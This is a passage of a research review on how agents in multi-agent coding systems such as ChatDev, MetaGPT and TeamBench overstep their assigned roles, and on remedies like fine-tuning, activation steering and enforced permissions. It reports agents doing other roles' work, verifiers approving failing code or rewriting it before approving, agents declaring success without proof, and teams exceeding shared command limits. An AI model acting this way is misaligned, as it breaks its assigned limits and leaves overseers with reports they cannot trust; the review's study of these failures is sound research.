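Some papers still cite figures from earlier versions of the MAST paper. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, gives the three groups' shares as 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. In version 3, they are about 44%, 32% and 24%.

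### Repairing ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues' main example of role disobedience in ChatDev is a chief product officer that ends its talk with the chief executive before they have dealt with all the requirements. They tested two fixes with GPT-4o on 32 programming tasks, such as a body mass index calculator and a two-player chess game. The original ChatDev completed 8 of the tasks (25.0%). New role prompts raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a new workflow raised it to 13 (40.6%).

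These are gains of three and five programs, and the paper reports no repeated runs for ChatDev. Even if neither repair broke a program that had worked before, a sign test would give p-values of 0.25 and 0.06, neither of which is significant at the usual 0.05 level. On HumanEval, success rose from 89.6% to 90.3% and 91.5%, which is about one and three more problems solved out of 164.

The new prompts gave the chief executive "the authority to make final decisions and terminate conversations when appropriate" and told the programmer, the tester and the reviewer whom they reported to. They also removed "fix bugs" from the reviewer's description and asked the reviewer to identify problems and suggest improvements, which reduced the overlap with the programmer's role. They told the tester to look for special cases, although ChatDev's original harness calls the tester only after a program has crashed.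 Any of these changes, or chance, could have produced the three extra successes.

In the new workflow, the company kept revising the program until the chief technology officer confirmed that the program had satisfied every review, or until the company reached a limit. This gave the programmer more attempts, so it is hard to know how much of the gain came from the officer's authority without a comparison that gave the old company as many calls to the model.

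It is also doubtful that the product officer broke a rule. Its original role prompt, which Gao and colleagues reprint, covers product design, strategy, vision, innovation, project management and marketing, but does not mention ending a conversation. ChatDev's phase prompt lets either colleague end the conversation once they agree, so the officer broke a rule only if it ended the conversation before they agreed.

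The original prompts hardly establish a hierarchy. They describe the chief executive as a leader and decision-maker, but its prompt also contains the line "I will give you one or more instructions, and you must help me", which makes it an assistant to its partner. The repair therefore added a rule that the company had lacked. Cemri and colleagues write that they ensured only superior agents could end conversations. But the new prompts in their appendix cover five jobs, not including the product officer's, so any rule against the product officer ending a conversation must be elsewhere, perhaps in the phase prompt or the code.

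An early ending also fits MAST's category of premature termination. If the judge model used that label instead, this might explain the 0% rate of role disobedience in the ChatDev runs.

The Berkeley group has since moved away from a single list for every system. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that no fixed list can anticipate failures of particular roles, because those roles don't exist until someone designs the system. Their method, AdaMAST, uses language models to derive failure types from a system's traces. It produced 13 role-specific types for one multi-agent programming system and none for a simple solver-verifier pair. Its lists for six domains overlapped by only 14% on average. For ChatDev, such a list could include "ends the talk before the executive agrees", which is much easier to check than "disobeys its role".

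MAST, the general list, still works fairly well. The coding agent SWE-agent solved 68% of a small benchmark when it checked its own work against MAST, and 70% when it used the AdaMAST list.

### Bad organization or weak models

Cemri and colleagues don't expect better models to remove all these failures. They compare multi-agent systems with human institutions and write that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when the structure is bad. Their evidence is that results changed when they altered the design and kept the model, as in the ChatDev repairs. When both companies used GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of system design and of coordination between agents than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many failures of checking. ChatDev's lower number of checking failures fits its design, which devotes whole phases to review and testing.

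The paper's experiment with AG2 is firmer than the one with ChatDev because it was run six times on 200 mathematics problems. With GPT-4, a clearer prompt that included a checking step raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier, with only the verifier allowed to finish, gave 85.5%, which was not a significant gain. With the newer GPT-4o, the prompt and the three roles each raised accuracy from 84.25% to about 89%.

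Another of the paper's examples supports the design view less well than Cemri and colleagues suggest. They asked ChatDev for a Wordle game that picked a new word each day without a fixed word bank, and it wrote one with a fixed list. They blame how ChatDev interprets requests, but the request was explicit, and a model that followed instructions better might have got it right in the same company.

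More recent evidence also shows that failures depend heavily on the model. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B lost its conversation history in 24% of runs, Kimi-K2 in 7% and Gemini in none. The system had a single agent, however, so the study can't show whether better models keep to their roles when working with other agents.

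Some kinds of failure persisted with stronger models. Gemini often declared success without adequate proof, and incorrect checking was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Sebin and colleagues recommend a check outside the model, such as confirmation that an alarm has cleared. They also write that changes such as better prompts had gained at most about 15.6%, and structural changes up to 53%. In the original paper, though, the 15.6-point gain came from ChatDev's new workflow, while ChatDev's new prompts gained 9.4 points.

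The evidence suggests that role disobedience depends mainly on the model. It was common with CodeLlama, rare with Qwen in the same two companies, and apparently rarer still with GPT-4o and Claude. But a product officer can't follow a rule that its prompt doesn't contain. One could separate the two explanations by running ChatDev's old and new prompts on both an old model and a current one, and counting the talks that end without agreement. If the current model waited for the executive even under the old prompts, the older model's weakness caused the early endings; if it waited only under the new prompts, the missing rule caused them.

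### Wrong roles in the code

A role can also go wrong before the model reads it. In *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026) studied problems that developers and users had reported on GitHub. They collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, including CAMEL, ChatDev and MetaGPT, and used a language model and then manual checks to find the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems.

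Role issues made up 3.8% of the reports, or 36 in total. In 30 of them, the software failed to assign a role properly. In CAMEL, for example, the process stopped because the compatibility scores for the user's role were too low. In the other six, the software stored the wrong label, as when AutoGen recorded a user agent's messages as the assistant's. Problems with coordination between agents and control of their work made up 22.0% of the reports.

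When Rehman and colleagues could find the cause of a role issue, it was usually in the workflow, how the program created or ran its agents, or the connections between components. The most common repairs changed the settings or how agents started up. If a copy of the model receives the reviewer's prompt by mistake and reviews the code, it is following the role it was given, even if the user wanted a programmer.

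The 3.8% is a share of reported problems and MAST's 1.5% is a share of failures in traces, so they can't be compared directly. People are also more likely to report a crash than a reviewer agent that quietly rewrites a file. One author did most of the classification, and only six of the reports came from ChatDev. Some role problems were put in other categories. For example, Rehman and colleagues count an AutoGen agent that used another agent's tools as a tool issue, although using those tools could easily mean doing the other agent's job.

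MAST has no category for many software problems. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) found that 63% of the failures it collected from GitHub were of types with no MAST counterpart, though MAST made finer distinctions about coordination between agents. Mislabelled messages can also cause failures that look like the model's own. In one report about Google's Agent Development Kit, the software labelled agents' replies as user input, and the other agents misread them. Someone who saw only the resulting conversation could easily conclude that the agents had forgotten their roles.

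## Role overstepping measured in ChatDev and MetaGPT

Role disobedience made up 1.5% of the failures in MAST, but two 2026 studies that looked specifically for role violations found them in a large share of tasks. In April, Zhou and colleagues reported that ChatDev's agents overstepped their roles in more than 40% of tasks. In October, Yang and colleagues reported rates of 42.67% for ChatDev and 25.33% for MetaGPT. Both teams ran the companies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, small open models from 2024. Both also reduced the rates sharply, Zhou's team by training the models and Yang's by adjusting the models' activations. However, the teams detected overstepping in very different ways, so they may not have measured the same behaviour.

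### Comparing messages with job descriptions

Zhou and colleagues wanted a number for how well an agent's messages match its own job description and nobody else's. They feed agent i's messages through the model and average the activations of the last layer, which gives a list of numbers bᵢ that represents their meaning. They turn each role description j into a list rⱼ in the same way. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

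sᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, rⱼ)

These similarities form a matrix with one row per agent and one column per role. A softmax converts each row into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ / τ)

The temperature τ sets how much a small difference in similarity counts. If each agent's messages matched its own role alone, the matrix of shares P would be the identity matrix I, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The distance ‖P − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, and the role clarity score is:

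score = 1 / (1 + ‖P − I‖)

If a company has two roles and each agent's messages are equally close to both role descriptions, every share is 0.5. Every entry of P − I is then 0.5 or −0.5, so the distance is √(4 × 0.25) = 1 and the score is 0.5. The untuned models scored 0.5328 (Qwen) and 0.5007 (Llama). If both agents have the same share p for their own role, the score is 1/(3 − 2p), so these scores correspond to shares of about 56% and 50%.

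The score therefore barely separated the chief executive from the chief product officer. This doesn't show that each was doing half of the other's job, because the two role prompts, which Gao and colleagues reprint, share much of their wording. If Zhou and colleagues embedded the whole prompts, almost anything either agent wrote would be about equally close to both. The score also depends on the temperature τ. With a gap of 0.05 between the two similarities, it is 0.51 at τ = 1 and 0.57 at τ = 0.1 for the same messages.

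### Training on conversations without overstepping

To reduce overstepping, Zhou and colleagues ran ChatDev with Qwen on tasks from SWE-Dev, a dataset in which programmers have to add features to existing software. They kept the conversations in which both agents stayed in role and trained the models to produce similar ones. They also added a role term to the usual training loss:

loss = text loss + λ × (−1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ

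The text loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the words of the good conversations. The role term falls as each agent's share for its own role rises, and λ sets the weight of the role term. Training covered only the executive and the product officer, because most of the overstepping happened in the conversation between those two. The table gives the results on 500 other SWE-Dev tasks.

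| Training | Qwen: overstepping | Qwen: score | Llama: overstepping | Llama: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.533 | 43.4% | 0.501 |
| Good conversations only | 10.6% | 0.521 | 0.0% | 0.530 |
| Good conversations and role term | 8.4% | 0.908 | 0.2% | 0.853 |

Nearly all of the improvement in behaviour came from the good conversations. Adding the role term lowered Qwen's violation rate by 2.2 points (11 tasks in 500), which could easily be chance, and raised Llama's violations from zero to one. But the role term accounted for almost all of the rise in the score.

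The two measures are therefore nearly independent. Overstepping falls sharply in the second row with little change in the score, while the score rises sharply in the third with little change in overstepping. This happens because the tuned model computes the embeddings of its own messages, while the role descriptions' embeddings stay fixed. The role term rewards the model for placing its messages nearer to the right description, which it can do by encoding the same words differently. The high scores show that the training achieved its objective, but they are weak evidence of what the agents did. Embedding the tuned agents' messages with the original model would have avoided the problem.

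### The marker as a sign of overstepping

The overstepping rate has a different weakness. Zhou and colleagues detect overstepping from the word INFO in angle brackets, which ends a discussion in ChatDev, but they don't say which agent has to write it for a task to count. When they also counted INFO without the brackets, Qwen's rate before training rose from 46.4% to 67.0%, so the marker must be treated as a sign of overstepping. They probably mean to catch the violation in MAST's example, where a product officer closes the discussion before the executive has decided.

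ChatDev's instructions allow either agent to end the discussion once they agree. Qian and colleagues write that the assistant, which is the product officer in this conversation, begins its reply with the marker (SOLUTION in their paper, in place of INFO) when the two have reached a consensus. Searching for the marker doesn't show whether they had agreed, so it may count a product officer that followed its instructions as a violator.

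A measure that relies on the marker would also miss more obvious violations. In a log that the GitHub user dnhkng posted, ChatDev tells the pair to "ONLY discuss the product modality", meaning the type of product. A product officer that started writing the program would break this rule without using the marker.

The product officer may not always have been the offender. It speaks first in each round, so training the executive can't stop the product officer from ending the discussion in its first reply. Yet training only the executive cut Llama's violation rate from 43.4% to 0.65%, so Llama's executive must have either committed most of the violations or prompted them. With Qwen, training only the executive had little effect (40.6%), while training only the product officer reduced the rate much more, to 18.0%.

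### Steering an agent back to its role

Yang and colleagues left the weights alone and changed the activations while the model was writing. They first gave the model N subtasks, each with and without the role prompt, and recorded the activations h at the last token of the input. The average difference is the role vector:

v = (1/N) Σₙ (hₙ with role − hₙ without role)

They then trained a detector for each role on activations from traces that a judge model, GPT-4o, had labelled as adherent or overstepping. It estimates the probability p that the agent is overstepping:

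p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. At every token, the program adds some of the role vector to the activations of one layer:

h′ = h + α p v

For Qwen, Yang and colleagues used layer 18 and a strength α of 1.2. Since v is the average push from the role prompt, a probability of 0.1 adds 12% of that push, and a probability of 0.9 adds 108%, roughly as if the prompt had counted twice.

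In one example, a ChatDev reviewer was supposed to comment on a program about cultural facts. The reviewer correctly pointed out that the program had no facts and no way for the user to interact with it, and suggested what to add. It then continued with "Here is an updated version of the code" and wrote the program itself. The detector's estimate had begun to rise before the reviewer started writing code. With steering, the reviewer instead told the programmer to add a source of facts, a way to select them and a way to exit.

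ChatDev's harness saves the reviewer's reply as a comment and doesn't write it to the program's files. When the reviewer rewrites the code, the new version reaches the program only if the programmer copies it. The programmer still has to read that version, and the cost of the run includes generating both versions.

Yang and colleagues compared steering with three other remedies on the 1,200 requests in SRDD, the dataset from the ChatDev paper. The first added two examples to the role prompt, one of good behaviour and one of overstepping. The second had GPT-4o check each reply and ask the agent to rewrite any that overstepped. The third was fine-tuning, using the method of Zhou and colleagues.

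| Remedy | ChatDev, Qwen: overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task | MetaGPT, Llama: overstepping | Quality | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.67% | 0.755 | 341 | 25.33% | 0.685 | 499 |
| Examples in the prompt | 25.92% | 0.813 | 294 | 18.75% | 0.724 | 453 |
| Check and rewrite | 15.25% | 0.811 | 461 | 15.33% | 0.745 | 531 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.50% | 0.830 | 228 | 19.33% | 0.722 | 361 |
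| Steering | 7.75% | 0.838 | 211 | 7.83% | 0.761 | 319 |

Steering did best on every measure in the table, and preparing it took about a ninth as much computation as fine-tuning. The simplest remedy, putting two examples in the prompt, removed about two-fifths of the overstepping in ChatDev and achieved about 70% of steering's gain in quality, without any access to the model's activations.

Adding the vector at a constant strength reduced overstepping in ChatDev further, to 5.92%. The method uses a detector because constant strength also lowered quality to 0.821 and sometimes made agents produce meaningless text when they were already keeping to their roles.

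### Planners and reviewers overstep most

Before applying the remedies, Yang and colleagues ran both companies with Qwen on 2,000 SWE-Dev tasks to measure how often each agent overstepped its role. In ChatDev, the chief executive overstepped in 35.7% of tasks, the product officer in 31.9% and the reviewer in 18.5%. In MetaGPT, the product manager overstepped in 19.2% and the project manager in 15.7%. No other role exceeded 2.1%.

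Most of these agents come early in the process, and all are supposed to plan or comment while another agent writes the program. A likely explanation is that developers train chat models to give the user a complete answer, so an executive that sees a request for a game tends to start making it. A programmer with the same tendency stays in role, because making the game is its job. MetaGPT's document templates seem to have restrained the architect (0.9%) much better than the two managers.

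### How far to trust the judge

GPT-4o labelled the traces used to train the detector and those used to evaluate it. Steering may therefore have taught the agents to avoid whatever GPT-4o labels as overstepping, including cases it mislabels. The instructions to GPT-4o were fairly careful. An agent overstepped only if it did another role's work, not if it discussed or suggested that work. Yang and colleagues checked the labels only for ChatDev with Qwen. They labelled a sample of 100 traces, half from each category, without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and agreed with them in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the role.

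Such a judge is accurate enough to establish the large fall in overstepping traces, from 987 to 132, but it is less reliable for measuring the rate that remains. ChatDev has three target roles, so 1,200 tasks produce at least 3,600 traces from those roles, and 132 is at most 3.7% of them. If the judge mislabels a few percent of traces, the true rate could be substantially higher or lower.

The rate of overstepping depends on whether it is measured by task or by trace. The 987 overstepping traces came from 512 tasks, or 42.67% of the total, but they were at most 27% of the traces from the three target roles. Including agents that rarely overstep, such as the programmer, would lower that share further.

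### Why one company has two rates

Zhou and colleagues also tested their models on SRDD. Before training, ChatDev with Qwen2.5-7B overstepped in 81.33% of cases, nearly twice the 42.67% that Yang and colleagues found with the same company, model and dataset.

Yang and colleagues report a lower violation rate than Zhou and colleagues, but neither the unit of counting nor the choice of roles can explain the difference. Both teams count a task once if it has at least one violation. Yang and colleagues count three roles and Zhou and colleagues two, which should have made Yang and colleagues' rate higher.

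The marker is the most likely cause of the disagreement between the two methods on SRDD. Most SRDD requests describe a complete application in a few sentences, so a product officer can probably name the type of product at once and close the discussion. The marker-based method would count that as overstepping, whereas GPT-4o would classify it as part of the product officer's job. The two methods roughly agree on SWE-Dev, where requests are about existing software and the type of product is an odd question. The separate rates for the executive and the product officer imply that at least one of them overstepped in between 35.7% and 67.6% of the SWE-Dev tasks that Yang and colleagues ran. The 46.4% that Zhou and colleagues found is within this range.

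Formatting may also have contributed to the gap. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the 81.33% includes markers without brackets, which made a difference of about 20 points on SWE-Dev. Their setup also seems to have differed in other ways. Consistency, the similarity between the request and the code, was 0.36 for their untrained company and 0.69 for the other team's, while 97% and 87% of the programs ran, respectively. Labelling one set of traces with both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

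Both papers also report a "role clarity score", but the formulas differ. Yang and colleagues use the cosine similarity between an agent's text and its own role prompt, without comparing the text with other roles, so an agent could score well by repeating its job description. Their score of 0.621 for untreated ChatDev therefore isn't comparable with the 0.5278 that Zhou and colleagues report for the same company on SRDD.

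### Better programs, by a little or a lot

Zhou and colleagues cut Qwen's overstepping on SRDD from 81.33% to 15.54%, but quality rose only from 0.677 to 0.691, and a slightly smaller share of programs ran. Quality rose more with Llama, from 0.617 to 0.676. Yang and colleagues raised quality with Qwen from 0.755 to 0.838, although they reduced overstepping by fewer points than Zhou and colleagues did.

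Both teams average completeness, executability and consistency, whereas the ChatDev paper multiplies them. If the teams multiplied them too, the first team's result for Qwen would be 0.244 before training and 0.271 after it, a relative gain of 11% instead of 2%. The second team's gain would be about 37%, so the difference between the studies would remain.

The main reason for this difference is probably that Yang and colleagues also treated the reviewer, whose comment goes straight into the programmer's next prompt. The executive and the product officer pass only a few words to the rest of the company, such as "desktop application", so their overstepping has little chance to damage the code. Steering itself is not the main reason, since quality rose nearly as much, to 0.830, when Yang and colleagues tried fine-tuning.

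About half of the gain from steering came from consistency, and neither study tested whether the programs did what the user asked. Yang and colleagues also report that tasks with overstepping in untreated ChatDev had 20.75% lower quality and took 86.24% longer. Difficult requests could account for part of that association by leading to both bad programs and confused agents. The experiments with remedies are better evidence because they ran the same requests each time.

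### What a role vector contains

Researchers had built role vectors before, mainly to improve a model's answers in a particular field. *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour* (2025) compared activations under role-specific and generic prompts, and found that larger models and deeper layers tended to give clearer directions. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) ran a more demanding test in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, using the same two small models as the ChatDev studies. They built vectors for six occupations, including a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law.

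The vectors were stable and distinct. The researchers extracted each one 30 times, and every extraction was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. Even the lawyer's and the professor's vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama. A model may therefore represent two roles quite differently inside even when the score of Zhou and colleagues barely distinguishes them.

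Controlling the models with these vectors was harder. With no role prompt, adding the vector raised the share of Qwen's answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3% to 32.0%, about as good as a role prompt. In Llama, the vector had a detectable effect at only one of three temperatures, where the gain was 7 points. The prompt and vector together worked best in single answers, but the advantage didn't last over 30 turns. Qwen's adherence fell from 2.62 to 2.21 out of 3 with both, and from 2.37 to 2.19 with the prompt alone.

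Yang and colleagues did not have this problem with Llama. They always kept the role prompt and used the vector to strengthen it. Stopping a reviewer from writing code may also be easier than making a model sound like a lawyer. ChatDev's conversations last at most ten turns, so a decline over 30 turns would not appear in them.

It is also not certain what the vectors strengthen. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that 36% to 84% of each vector's squared length lay along a direction common to all six roles, so steering a reviewer could work partly by making the model more obedient to whatever role it has. In Qwen, the part specific to one occupation alone produced 16.9 points of the 22.8-point gain, compared with 4.4 for the common part. Yang and colleagues varied the strength of the vector in their ablations but not its direction. Steering the reviewer with the executive's vector would have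 shown whether the specific role mattered in ChatDev too.

### Larger and newer models

All the main results so far come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than current frontier models. Yang and colleagues found that a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, overstepped modestly less often, in 35.8% of tasks compared with 55.9% for the smallest model they tried. Zhou and colleagues measured overstepping in DeepSeek Chat, a much larger model, but did not test their remedy on it.

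Nobody appears to have published an overstepping rate for a current frontier model in ChatDev or MetaGPT. The traces needed to measure one would be easy to produce. *Tokenomics* (2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 tasks and logged every prompt and response to count the tokens used in each stage of development. A judge could also search these logs for overstepping.

Hsu, Gong and colleagues (2026) made the closest recent measurement in *OpenCollab*, a framework for teams of coding agents. In their basic team, a lead agent receives a programming task and chooses the final version. It may brief two coders or do all the work itself. A run counts as adherent if both coders did some work. On 36 tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna's team was adherent in 97.2% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's in 66.7% and Qwen3.8-Flash's in 47.2%.

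These figures measure participation rather than overstepping. A lead that fixes the bug alone stays within its role, which allows it to edit code, and the framework blocks any tool call outside an agent's permissions. The figures do suggest that newer models still vary greatly in how much they use the team structure they are given. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the model. When the prompt made delegation mandatory, the Qwen team's adherence rose from 47.2% to 91.7%.

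Following the organization chart more closely did not produce better code. GPT-5.6-Luna's team solved 61.1% of the tasks, while Qwen's team, which often left its coders idle, solved 75.0%. When delegation was mandatory, Qwen's team solved 72.2%, a difference of one task out of 36. Hsu and colleagues found that rerunning a lone agent changed the outcome of 13.9% of the tasks.

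## TeamBench: roles enforced by system permissions

An agent can ignore an instruction in its role prompt to leave other roles' work alone, but permissions, like those of Claude Code's read-only reviewer, can prevent it from doing that work. Yubin Kim and colleagues, mostly at MIT and Google, compared the two approaches in TeamBench, a benchmark from May 2026. It has 851 task templates, 650 of them from GitHub bug reports.

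### Three roles and five conditions

Each team has a planner, an executor and a verifier. Each role runs in its own container, a sealed environment that holds only the files the role may use.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full requirements | Reads | – | Reads |
| Short brief | Reads | Reads | – |
| Project files | – | Reads and writes | Reads |
| Commands and tests | – | Runs | – |
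| Final verdict | – | – | Writes |

Therefore, no single role can read all the requirements, change the code and approve the result. The verifier can't run the tests either, so it has to judge the code by reading it and the executor's test logs.

In one task, a project combines Python, Go and JavaScript parts, and the build fails because they are written for different file layouts. Only the full requirements specify the correct layout. The planner has to pass this on, the executor has to rearrange the files, and the verifier has to confirm that everything builds. A fixed program, the grader, then runs a set of checks. The score is the share of checks that succeed, and a run passes only if all of them do.

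The researchers ran tasks under five conditions:

- Solo is one agent with access to everything.
- Restricted is one agent without the full requirements.
- No Plan is an executor and a verifier.
- No Evaluation is a planner and an executor.
- Full is the whole team.

On the build task, the restricted agent chose the wrong layout and scored 0.10. The solo agent spent most of its turns on the wrong part of the build and scored 0.45. The full team scored 1.00 after the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build.

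### The same roles by prompt and by permission

To find out what enforcement adds, the researchers ran 25 tasks twice with models from three companies. In the prompt-only version, each agent knew its role but could use the other roles' files and tools. In a second version, the containers enforced the roles, and in a third, the agents also shared their conversation history. This produced 400 valid runs.

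| | Prompt only | Enforced | Enforced, shared history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 150 | 148 | 102 |
| Runs passed | 42.7% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Turns that broke a role | 6.4% | 6.2% | 8.9% |

Enforcement made no significant difference to the pass rate (p = 0.907 after correction for multiple tests), but with only about 150 runs on each side, the experiment could have missed a real difference of several percentage points.

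Enforcement did change how the agents divided the work. Verifiers tried to edit the code 256 times in the prompt-only runs and 72 times in the enforced runs, where the system blocked the edits. But the number of times executors did the planning rose from 261 to 416. The total for these two kinds of violation fell only from 517 to 488, so enforcement mostly moved violations from the verifier to the executor. This explains why the share of turns that broke a role hardly changed.

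The restriction may have caused the extra planning. An executor that can't open the requirements has to work out what to do from the brief and the planner's messages, and the rules for detecting violations may count this as planning. Planning by the executor is probably less harmful than code editing by the verifier, because the verifier still checks the executor's work. When a verifier edits the code and then approves it, the final version gets no independent check.

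The two teams would have looked equivalent from their pass rates alone. The same problem affects experiments that remove a role to measure its value. If the verifier has been repairing code, removing it also takes away a second programmer, so the fall in the score is weak evidence of the value of checking.

The higher violation rate with shared history could mean that agents imitate the other roles' messages when they can read them. But a different mix of models could also explain the rise, because a usage limit on Gemini-3 Flash removed 48 of the shared-history version's 150 planned runs and left it with almost no Gemini runs.

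Permissions still matter with newer models. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, used GPT-6 Sol on a TeamBench task that allows the whole team 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, running 57 to 72 commands. Because the limit applied to the whole team, each agent could have a good reason to run one more command. When the agents could see the current count, the median fell from 70 to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the harness refused the twenty-first command, every team stopped at 20, and the average score did not fall. Fixed quotas for each role also worked.

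### Verifiers that approve failing work

In another experiment, the researchers tried every assignment of three small models to the three roles, which made 27 teams and 2,025 runs. Of these runs, 1,083 had both a verdict from the verifier and a result from the grader. The grader failed 778 of them, and the verifiers had approved 384 (49.4%) of those 778.

| Verifier | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
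|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| All three | 49.4% | 6.6% |

The verifiers' verdicts were correct in 62.7% of the runs. A verifier that rejected every submission would have been correct in 71.8%, though it would be useless in practice.

The other 942 runs had no valid verdict, often because of a software error or a timeout. Counting them all as failing work that the verifier rejected lowers the approval rate to 22.3%. This favors the verifiers, since a run that crashes before the verdict hasn't rejected anything. The 49.4% rate may somewhat overstate how often verifiers approved failing work, because the grader can be wrong too. For 32 of the 90 tasks on the main leaderboard, the researchers had no solution known to pass. On tasks kept after an audit of the graders, the verifiers approved 38.7% of failing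 work.

Verifiers failed in three typical ways. Some approved the work in a single line, with no sign that they had looked at it, some repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete, and some rewrote the code. Only the rewriting oversteps the verifier's role. The one-line approvals resemble the incomplete checking that MAST found common in other systems. Read-only access prevents verifiers from rewriting the code but doesn't ensure that they read it.

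Human verifiers were lenient too. In 11 sessions with human teams, they approved the work every time, although the median submission passed only 83% of the grader's checks. Most of the tasks were hard and only nine people took part, so the sessions don't show whether people or models check more carefully.

### Leniency towards a model's own family

Models might go easy on their own work, which would be a further problem for a company built from one model. The approval rates in the table don't show whether this happens, because they are averages over several executors. The pass rates of the 27 teams allow an indirect check, because each executor worked with each verifier equally often. Teams whose executor and verifier came from the same company passed 19.3% of their runs on average, and the others passed 16.6%. Sharing a model therefore did not visibly lower the pass rate, but the difference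 could be chance, and a lenient verifier can approve bad work without changing the pass rate.

Studies of single answers give more direct evidence. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models accepted wrong answers more often from themselves, their own model family, and models whose outputs resembled their own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, and all six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors. The analysis adjusted for each verifier's general leniency and for which model had produced the answer.

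Evidence that models prefer their own writing just because it is theirs is weaker. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies confused bias with quality, since a model that writes better answers than its rival is right to prefer them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable preference for a model's own text over other models' text.

In *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of short programs, only Claude Haiku clearly preferred its own solutions, choosing them over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek also chose Claude's solutions over DeepSeek's, 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. Much of Claude's additional preference for its own solutions came from favoring code with more documentation. DeepSeek preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

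These results are compatible if the main problem is shared mistakes. Two copies that misread a requirement the same way will agree on the wrong program, even if neither favors its own style. Making one of them the verifier doesn't give it different knowledge. A verifier from another model family should catch more of these errors. However, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini-3 Flash differed so much in TeamBench that choosing a strict verifier may matter more than choosing an unrelated one.

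### When a team does better than one agent

Across 155 tasks with Gemini-3 Flash, the full team scored only 0.5 points out of 100 more than the solo agent, which was not significant (p = 0.20). The difference varied with how well the solo agent did. In the fifth of tasks where the solo agent did worst, the team gained 15.7 points. Where the solo agent already scored at least 90, changes that came from the verifier lowered the team's score by about 10 points.

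On a task involving a bug in Django, a Python framework for websites, adding a verifier lowered the team's score. A planner and an executor scored 0.33 without one. In the full team, the verifier asked for an unnecessary safeguard, and the executor overcorrected and broke one of the original tests. The full team scored 0.25, the same as the solo agent.

But sorting tasks by the solo agent's score exaggerates this pattern. Some tasks fall into the lowest fifth because the solo agent was unlucky, so a second solo attempt would also tend to score higher on them. Similarly, a second attempt would tend to score lower on tasks in the highest fifth, because some of those scores were lucky. Using one set of solo runs to sort the tasks and another to compare with the team would remove this effect.

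The team also makes two to three times as many calls to the model as a solo agent. On a set of 28 tasks, more planning didn't bring the solo agent up to the team's score of 0.754. The solo agent scored 0.704 normally, 0.640 when told to make a detailed plan, and 0.698 when it worked in two stages. But a comparison with equal numbers of calls was still unfinished when the researchers published the benchmark.

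The required verdict file also distorted the comparison, because the original grader failed any run without one and solo agents often didn't write it. Heng reanalysed 164 matched combinations of model and task. Under the original rule, the team passed 35.4% and the fully informed solo agent passed 15.9%. When a missing verdict alone no longer counted as failure, the team passed 36.0% and the solo agent 31.1%. This reduced the team's lead from 19.5 points to 4.9, and the remaining lead could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

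The leaderboard uses the more lenient rule, but some of its solo results are still odd. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 12.2% of tasks when it could read the full requirements and 31.1% when it couldn't. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 12.2% and 35.6%. More information should not make an agent that much worse, so the solo scores for these models are a poor baseline. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model on the list, passed 35.6% alone and 37.8% as a team, a difference of two tasks out of 90.

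Heng also found that the team did 13.4 points better than an agent without the requirements. That is less surprising, because the planner gives the executor information that that agent never receives. Much of this information is lost, though, as on average only 21% of the planner's key terms from the requirements appeared in the executor's work.

### Stronger models and smaller gains

The Opus team's small lead fits Gao and colleagues' finding that their coding team's advantage shrank with newer models. They also found that moving from older models to Gemini 2.0 Flash reduced MetaGPT's lead over a single agent on HumanEval from 20.7 points to 3.0, and the lead of agents that debate school mathematics from 8 points to 0.8.

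MetaGPT's lead probably fell less than it appears, because the older comparison seems to use the low GPT-4 score that Hong and colleagues had taken from OpenAI. The fall in mathematics is harder to dismiss. A stronger single agent leaves fewer errors to correct, but the debaters also corrected a smaller share of them, 13% with Gemini compared with about 35% with the older model.

Teams still outperformed a single agent on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, using 220 times as many input tokens and 11 times as many output tokens. The benefit of teams may therefore shift to harder tasks as models improve, rather than disappear.

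### Checking each message against a role contract

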